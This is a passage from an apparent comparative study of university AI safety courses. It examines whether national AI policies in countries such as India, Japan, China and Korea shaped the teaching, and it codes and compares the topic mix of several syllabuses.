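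| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025, without penalties | Since February 2024 | None found, but a separate state scheme certifies AI literacy programmes |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Since November 2024 | None found |
| Brazil | AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 | None found | None found |

In India, influence seems to have run from teaching to policy. Ravindran, one of the three teachers of the NPTEL course, led the committee that drafted the government's guidelines. The course first ran in 2024, the year before the guidelines came out. The guidelines recommend more training in AI but don't specify what it should cover. India's safety institute is a network meant to work through universities and other research bodies, so it could support teaching later. The education ministry already funds NPTEL, but the platform has courses on hundreds of subjects,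 so the funding doesn't show that the ministry wanted one on AI safety.

Of the four, Japan has the clearest link between policy and teaching, through a scheme older than its AI law. Since 2021 the education ministry has certified university programmes in mathematics, data science and AI. The government aimed for about 500,000 students a year, roughly everyone who enters higher education, to learn the basics. The model curriculum for the basic level includes a part on issues to watch for when using data and AI, such as privacy, bias and information security. This fits Phan and colleagues' finding that Japanese universities mostly teach sensible use and discussion, since a programme can meet such a standard without asking any student to test a model.

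Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, universities are expected to do research and train specialists, but the act doesn't set a syllabus. The country's AI safety institute publishes guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming. A lecturer could build a practical class on these guides, but no such course has been found.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which includes safety duties for developers of the most powerful models, came into force on 22 January 2026, just before Oh's course on trustworthy machine learning at KAIST that spring. Oh probably brought the subject with him from the University of Tübingen, where he had already taught a course with the same title, rather than taking it up because of the Act. A textbook based on the Tübingen course appeared in 2023. The state did contribute by funding KAIST's graduate school of AI from 2019.

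Brazil's AI bill went from the Senate to the Chamber of Deputies, and it is unconfirmed whether it has become law. Law schools could already teach from the country's data protection law, which has been in force since 2020 and lets people request a review of decisions that a computer made about them. For example, a lecturer can ask what a bank has to explain when its computer rejects a loan application. Saavedra's course on AI and governance at Mackenzie probably dates from 2022, a year before the Senate received the current bill, though an earlier AI bill was already before Congress.

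### Does policy cause the teaching?

If policy were the main cause of AI safety teaching, courses should mostly appear after the policies that call for them. Several didn't.

| Course | Earliest date found | Related policy | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics of AI, Helsinki | 2020 | EU literacy duty, 2025 | Course |
| AGI safety, ENS Ulm | 2022 | EU literacy duty, 2025 | Course |
| Responsible AI, Science Tokyo | 2023 | Safety institute, 2024 | Course |
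| AI safety, IIIT Hyderabad | Spring 2024 | Safety institute, 2025 | Course |
| Alignment, Peking University | August 2024 | TC260 framework, September 2024 | Course |
| BrevetAI, Paris-Saclay | September 2025 | France 2030, 2021 | Policy |
| Trustworthy machine learning, KAIST | Spring 2026 | AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Policy, but the teacher had an earlier course |

The table can't rule out the influence of policy altogether, because governments usually signal their intentions years in advance. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so a European lecturer could have been preparing for it in 2022. In China, a Communist Party meeting linked AI safety with national security in July 2024, the month before Zhu's entry for the alignment course. A month is a short time to plan a university course, but officials may have discussed the subject with academics beforehand.

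Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Harbin Institute of Technology had AI schools and general AI courses by 2024, according to Global Times' *China adds 38 new undergraduate majors across AI, energy and other disciplines* (2026). This was before China's 2026 plan to make AI a foundation course, but after the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017. The 2026 plan may extend to all universities what the best-funded ones started under the 2017 plan.

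In its framework, TC260 calls for AI safety education, and two leading universities helped found the Chinese association, but no known course has resulted from either. Searches may have missed some, especially in Chinese, and universities may need more than two years to respond. However, the new degree in embodied intelligence went from planning to enrolment in less time than that. The ministry was pushing for that degree, while nobody has a comparable responsibility for AI safety teaching.

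Policy seems to matter most where a university can't act without it. A Chinese university needs the ministry's approval to offer an AI degree, so the number offering one couldn't have grown from 35 to more than 600 without policy, even if employers' demand drove the growth. An elective, by contrast, needs a willing lecturer and the department's agreement. The lecturers' interests explain the courses at ENS Ulm, Hyderabad and probably Peking better than any law does.

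Better evidence would come from comparing similar universities inside and outside a policy's reach. Suppose the share of EU universities with AI literacy training for staff rose from 20% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while in Switzerland it rose from 20% to 45%. These numbers are invented. Without Article 4, the EU share might have risen by the same 25 points as the Swiss one, so the estimated effect of the duty is

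(55 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 10 percentage points.

Most of the 35-point increase in the EU probably came from the spread of chatbots, so the EU figures alone would overstate the law's effect. The 10-point estimate of that effect could still be too low, because the Act also covers Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and Swiss universities may train people for them.

Application files would help too, since they record why a university wants to teach something. For example, one of the 38 new Chinese majors is in auditing natural resources and the environment. Chinese law requires such audits when local officials leave office. In its application, quoted by 中国教育新闻网, Nanjing Audit University reported that some local audit offices couldn't do this work because they had nobody qualified. The university used this shortage, which the law had exposed, to justify the degree. A law that required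 qualified people to test powerful AI models before release could give universities a similar reason to teach AI safety.

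## What the syllabuses share and where they differ

If a country's policy largely determined how its universities teach AI safety, courses in the same country should resemble one another. Course titles are a poor guide to whether they do, so the comparison has to use the lectures, weeks or topics that each syllabus lists.

### The coding method

Researchers who compare syllabuses usually code them, which means sorting the content into fixed categories. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026), which covers an evolving set of 16 courses, codes technical systems, harms to society and workplace skills. A skill counts if the syllabus names it or an activity makes students practise it. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* used a language model for some of the work, with its counts checked by hand. When the instructions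 were loosely worded, the model returned words such as "many" and "several" instead of numbers.

A simpler scheme is enough here. It has seven categories:

- Machine learning background, including how AI agents work
- Attacks and robustness
- Alignment, which includes ways of changing or supervising a model's behaviour
- Interpretability, which includes other ways of explaining a model's decisions
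- Fairness, privacy and ethics
- Law and policy
- Risks from advanced AI, such as loss of control, power-seeking and extinction

A unit is a lecture, a week or a listed topic, depending on the syllabus. Each unit goes into the category that fits most of its listed content, whatever its title. If there is a tie, it goes into the category of the content listed first. A topic that fits two categories is classified under the lecturer's heading. For example, working out whose records a model was trained on counts as privacy in Zurich and as an attack in Zhejiang. Exams, project presentations, panel discussions and introductions without listed content don't count as units.

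In Saha's proposal for IIT Kanpur, three of the 14 lectures (21%) would be on alignment, three on policy, and two each on machine learning background, transparency and the principles of ethics.

The last two lectures, "Risks of AI models", are harder to classify. Their listed topics are toxicity, bias, goal misspecification, adversarial attacks and jailbreaking. Two topics, toxicity and bias, belong with fairness and ethics, two are attacks, and goal misspecification belongs with alignment. The tie-break uses the topic listed first, which is toxicity, so both lectures count under fairness, privacy and ethics, bringing that category to four lectures.

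### The counts

| Course | Units | Background | Attacks | Alignment | Interpretability | Fairness, privacy, ethics | Law, policy | Advanced AI | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIT Kanpur (proposed) | 14 lectures | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| IIT Kharagpur (safety) | 17 topics | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NPTEL | 24 topics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
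| Zhejiang | 11 topics | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BIMSA | 5 lectures | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HKUST (Guangzhou), responsible AI | 12 lectures | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shibaura | 6 weeks | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ETH Zurich, 2025 | 12 lectures | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last column includes hallucinations, uncertainty, watermarks and evaluation. NPTEL's syllabus groups weeks into pairs that mix several subjects, so its row is a count of the bullet points that Kumaraguru and colleagues list before the panel discussions. Zhejiang's row is a count of the headings in Ji's table of contents.

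Two important courses, the Turing Seminar and Peking University's alignment course, are missing because neither CeSIA nor Zhu lists the sessions.

Attacks are the only safety subject that appears in all eight courses. The table shows a zero for Kanpur, but its unit on risks includes them, and Phan and colleagues include prompt injection and data poisoning in Shibaura's learning objectives. One reason may be that attacks make good exercises, since an attack either works or fails. Seven courses teach machine learning background, while ETH Zurich expects students to know it already. Each of the other five categories lacks its own unit in at least half of the courses.

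Phan and colleagues found "a consistent three-part spine" in their sample of university courses: what models can do, safety concepts, and evaluation work such as designing tests and analysing failures. The first two parts are easy to find in these eight syllabuses. The third is harder to see in a list of lectures because students often do it in assignments. Students at IIT Kharagpur have two programming assignments, and those in Zurich build a system in groups.

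### One unit coded two ways

Kanpur's unit on risks could equally count as a unit on attacks. A third option is to split the unit's two lectures evenly among its five listed items, at 0.4 lectures each.

| Treatment of "Risks of AI models" | Attacks | Alignment | Fairness, privacy, ethics | Law, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fairness and ethics | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| As attacks | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
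| Split among its items | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3 |

Ethics is the largest subject in the first row, alignment and law tie for largest in the second, and alignment is the largest in the third. The title, "Ethics in AI", therefore matches the largest subject under only one of three reasonable codings.

Kharagpur's result also depends on how topics are classified. Model editing, machine unlearning and model merging count as alignment in the table because they change how a trained model behaves. If they counted as general machine learning, the course would have six background topics and five alignment topics. The ranking of subjects within a course is therefore unreliable when the counts are close, but no plausible reclassification would give Zhejiang's unit as much alignment as Kharagpur's course.

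### What the counts cannot show

Units differ in length. Kanpur's three alignment lectures would last 150 minutes in total and BIMSA's single lecture was scheduled for 145, but the table makes Kanpur appear to teach three times as much. NPTEL's "Privacy & Fairness in AI" is one of 24 topics (4%) but takes up two of the 12 weeks (17%).

A lecture's title also may not match its content. The HKUST (Guangzhou) lecture "Uncertainty in AI" lists methods for explaining a model's decisions, so it counts as interpretability. Only titles are available for Kharagpur and most of the Zurich lectures, so similar mismatches there would go unnoticed.

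A list of lectures doesn't show what the assignments cover. The Guangzhou course's lectures score zero for fairness, privacy and ethics, but two of its three assignments are about bias and privacy.

Broad categories can hide changes in what a course covers. Under the same rules, the 2024 edition of ETH Zurich's course has four lectures on fairness, privacy and ethics, and the 2025 edition has three. The 2025 edition dropped both fairness lectures and added one on privacy.

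The sample isn't random either. These courses are in the table because their content is public in enough detail to count. Most of their teachers are computer scientists or engineers, and adding the law courses in São Paulo and Bogotá would raise the share of law even if no university changed what it teaches.

### Does the country explain the differences?

A simple measure helps to compare whole courses. Let x_c be the share of course X's units in category c, and y_c the same for course Y. Their overlap is

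overlap(X, Y) = Σ min(x_c, y_c),

summed over the seven named categories. The last column of the table doesn't count, because a lecture on watermarks has little in common with one on hallucinations.

The Kharagpur and Shibaura syllabuses overlap by 71%, which is the sum of the smaller share for each topic (18% for background, 47% for alignment and 6% for advanced AI). The 2024 and 2025 editions of the Zurich course overlap by 83%.

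Courses in the same country seem somewhat more alike, although the table has only six same-country pairs, drawn from three Indian and three Chinese courses. These pairs overlap by 47% on average, compared with 31% for the 22 pairs from different countries. Counting Kanpur's risks unit as attacks changes the averages only slightly, to 48% and 33%.

National policy isn't needed to explain this. The most similar syllabuses within one country are NPTEL's and Kanpur's, at 60%, and the Kanpur proposal probably borrows from the NPTEL outline. The most similar pair overall, Kharagpur's and Shibaura's, comes from two different countries. Kanpur and Kharagpur are both public institutes under the same national guidelines, but Kanpur's proposal has three lectures on policy and Kharagpur's list has none.

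Three courses in France, all under the same EU law, differ more sharply, though there isn't enough detail about them for the table. The Turing Seminar is mainly about general-purpose AI and loss of control. *Responsible Machine Learning* (Bellet and Vayatis, 2025), a course in the same master's programme, covers privacy, fairness and explainability. *Sécurité de l'IA* (Gimenez, 2024) describes 15 hours of classes at CentraleSupélec's Rennes campus on using AI for cybersecurity and on attacking neural networks.

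The Rennes title also bears on the linguistic explanation for China's attack courses. *Sécurité de l'IA* means protection from attack in Rennes, but the same words in CeSIA's name refer to safety in general. The phrase can evidently mean either, and the specialists who use it decide which meaning students learn.

### The San Diego comparison

As a further comparison, this time from an English-speaking country, *Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025) sets out 16 lectures at the University of California, San Diego. Five cover machine learning background and four cover attacks. Alignment, privacy and existential threats get one each. The other four cover detecting and watermarking AI-generated content, topics that fit none of the seven categories.

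| Course | Overlap with San Diego |
|---|---|
| BIMSA | 58% |
| Zhejiang | 52% |
| HKUST (Guangzhou) | 50% |
| Shibaura | 44% |
| IIT Kharagpur | 42% |
| ETH Zurich | 31% |
| NPTEL | 29% |
| IIT Kanpur | 27% |

The three Chinese courses overlap more with San Diego's (53% on average) than with one another (47%). This holds even if BIMSA's last lecture was about alternatives to transformers instead of alignment. Combining machine learning basics with attacks is therefore not distinctively Chinese. Chinese policy and the word *anquan* may still have influenced the Chinese courses, but a Californian lecturer chose a similar mixture without either.

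Courses in English-speaking countries don't share a single approach, and neither do Indian ones. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) lists four topics for a five-day course in Oxford: the alignment problem, alignment methods and their evaluation, interpretability and monitoring, and the social side of alignment. Counting three of these as alignment and one as interpretability gives a 6% overlap with the San Diego course, lower than for any course in the table. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, has a week on agency and decision theory that includes power-seeking and corrigibility.

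The remaining possible national difference is in whether courses cover risks from advanced AI. Wang's lecture on existential threats includes a student presentation arguing that AI is one, followed by a class discussion of what the students think. None of the three Chinese courses in the table has a unit on risks from advanced AI. But neither do four of the other five, if Kharagpur's superalignment and Shibaura's talk on corrigibility count as alignment rather than as risks from advanced AI, so the difference could easily be chance.

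### Does the teacher's department explain them?

If this explanation is right, security specialists teach attacks and other computer scientists teach a wider range of subjects. Ji's unit, in which 8 of the 11 topics are on attacks and defences, fits this pattern, as does the trustworthy AI course at the University of Duisburg-Essen.

A seminar called "AI Safety" at the security centre CISPA is an exception, as it appears to cover much more than attacks. Its topics include value alignment, robustness and the governance of powerful AI systems, and its description mentions the long-term challenges of autonomous agents. The seminar has no public list of sessions, so it is unclear how much time each topic gets.

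The explanation also fails among computer scientists. The Zurich and Kharagpur syllabuses overlap by 12%, since half of the Zurich lectures are about attacks and robustness and nearly half of the Kharagpur topics are about alignment. The courses at Duisburg-Essen and TU Graz have almost the same title, but the first is mostly about threats, while the second emphasises monitoring models for changes in their data and testing systems trained by reinforcement learning.

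Lecturers' own research explains the differences between syllabuses better than their department does. Ji teaches attacks that he helped to discover, and the Zurich course teaches DeepPoly, which researchers at ETH developed. But a zero in the table may only mean that another course at the same university covers the subject, as one does with fairness at Kharagpur.

### Does the source of the readings explain them?

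*Special Topics in AI* (Keswani, 2026) has the most detailed reading list. It is for a responsible AI course, probably at IIT Delhi, judging by the course code. The schedule has two weeks each on fairness and alignment, and other weeks on causation, explainability, robustness and public participation. This mix of topics differs from that of each of the three Indian courses in the table.

Two of the 16 required readings for weeks 2 to 10 deal specifically with India, one on gender bias in language models and the other on rethinking fairness for India. Optional readings cover AI's poor understanding of caste and what health workers in rural India think of explainable AI. For alignment, Keswani assigns 30 pages of the review by Yang's group in Beijing, along with American papers. The readings come from different countries depending on the subject, so their origin can't explain the course as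 a whole.

The course or curriculum a lecturer starts from may shape a syllabus more than location does. The first ENS course and the campus course in Hyderabad both drew on AGI Safety Fundamentals, and both cover the same unusual topics, goal misgeneralisation and scalable oversight. Lecturers can also easily borrow material from other countries, which would help explain why location is such a weak guide to content.

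However, the choice of topics may also determine the readings, since a lecturer who already wants to teach power-seeking will choose a book that covers it. The Fields Institute suggests Hendrycks's textbook and lecture notes from Toronto, Cornell and Harvard, but its teachers may have planned the topics before choosing the readings. A fairer test would be a course that a new lecturer inherited along with its reading list. If the topics stayed the same, the readings probably influenced them.
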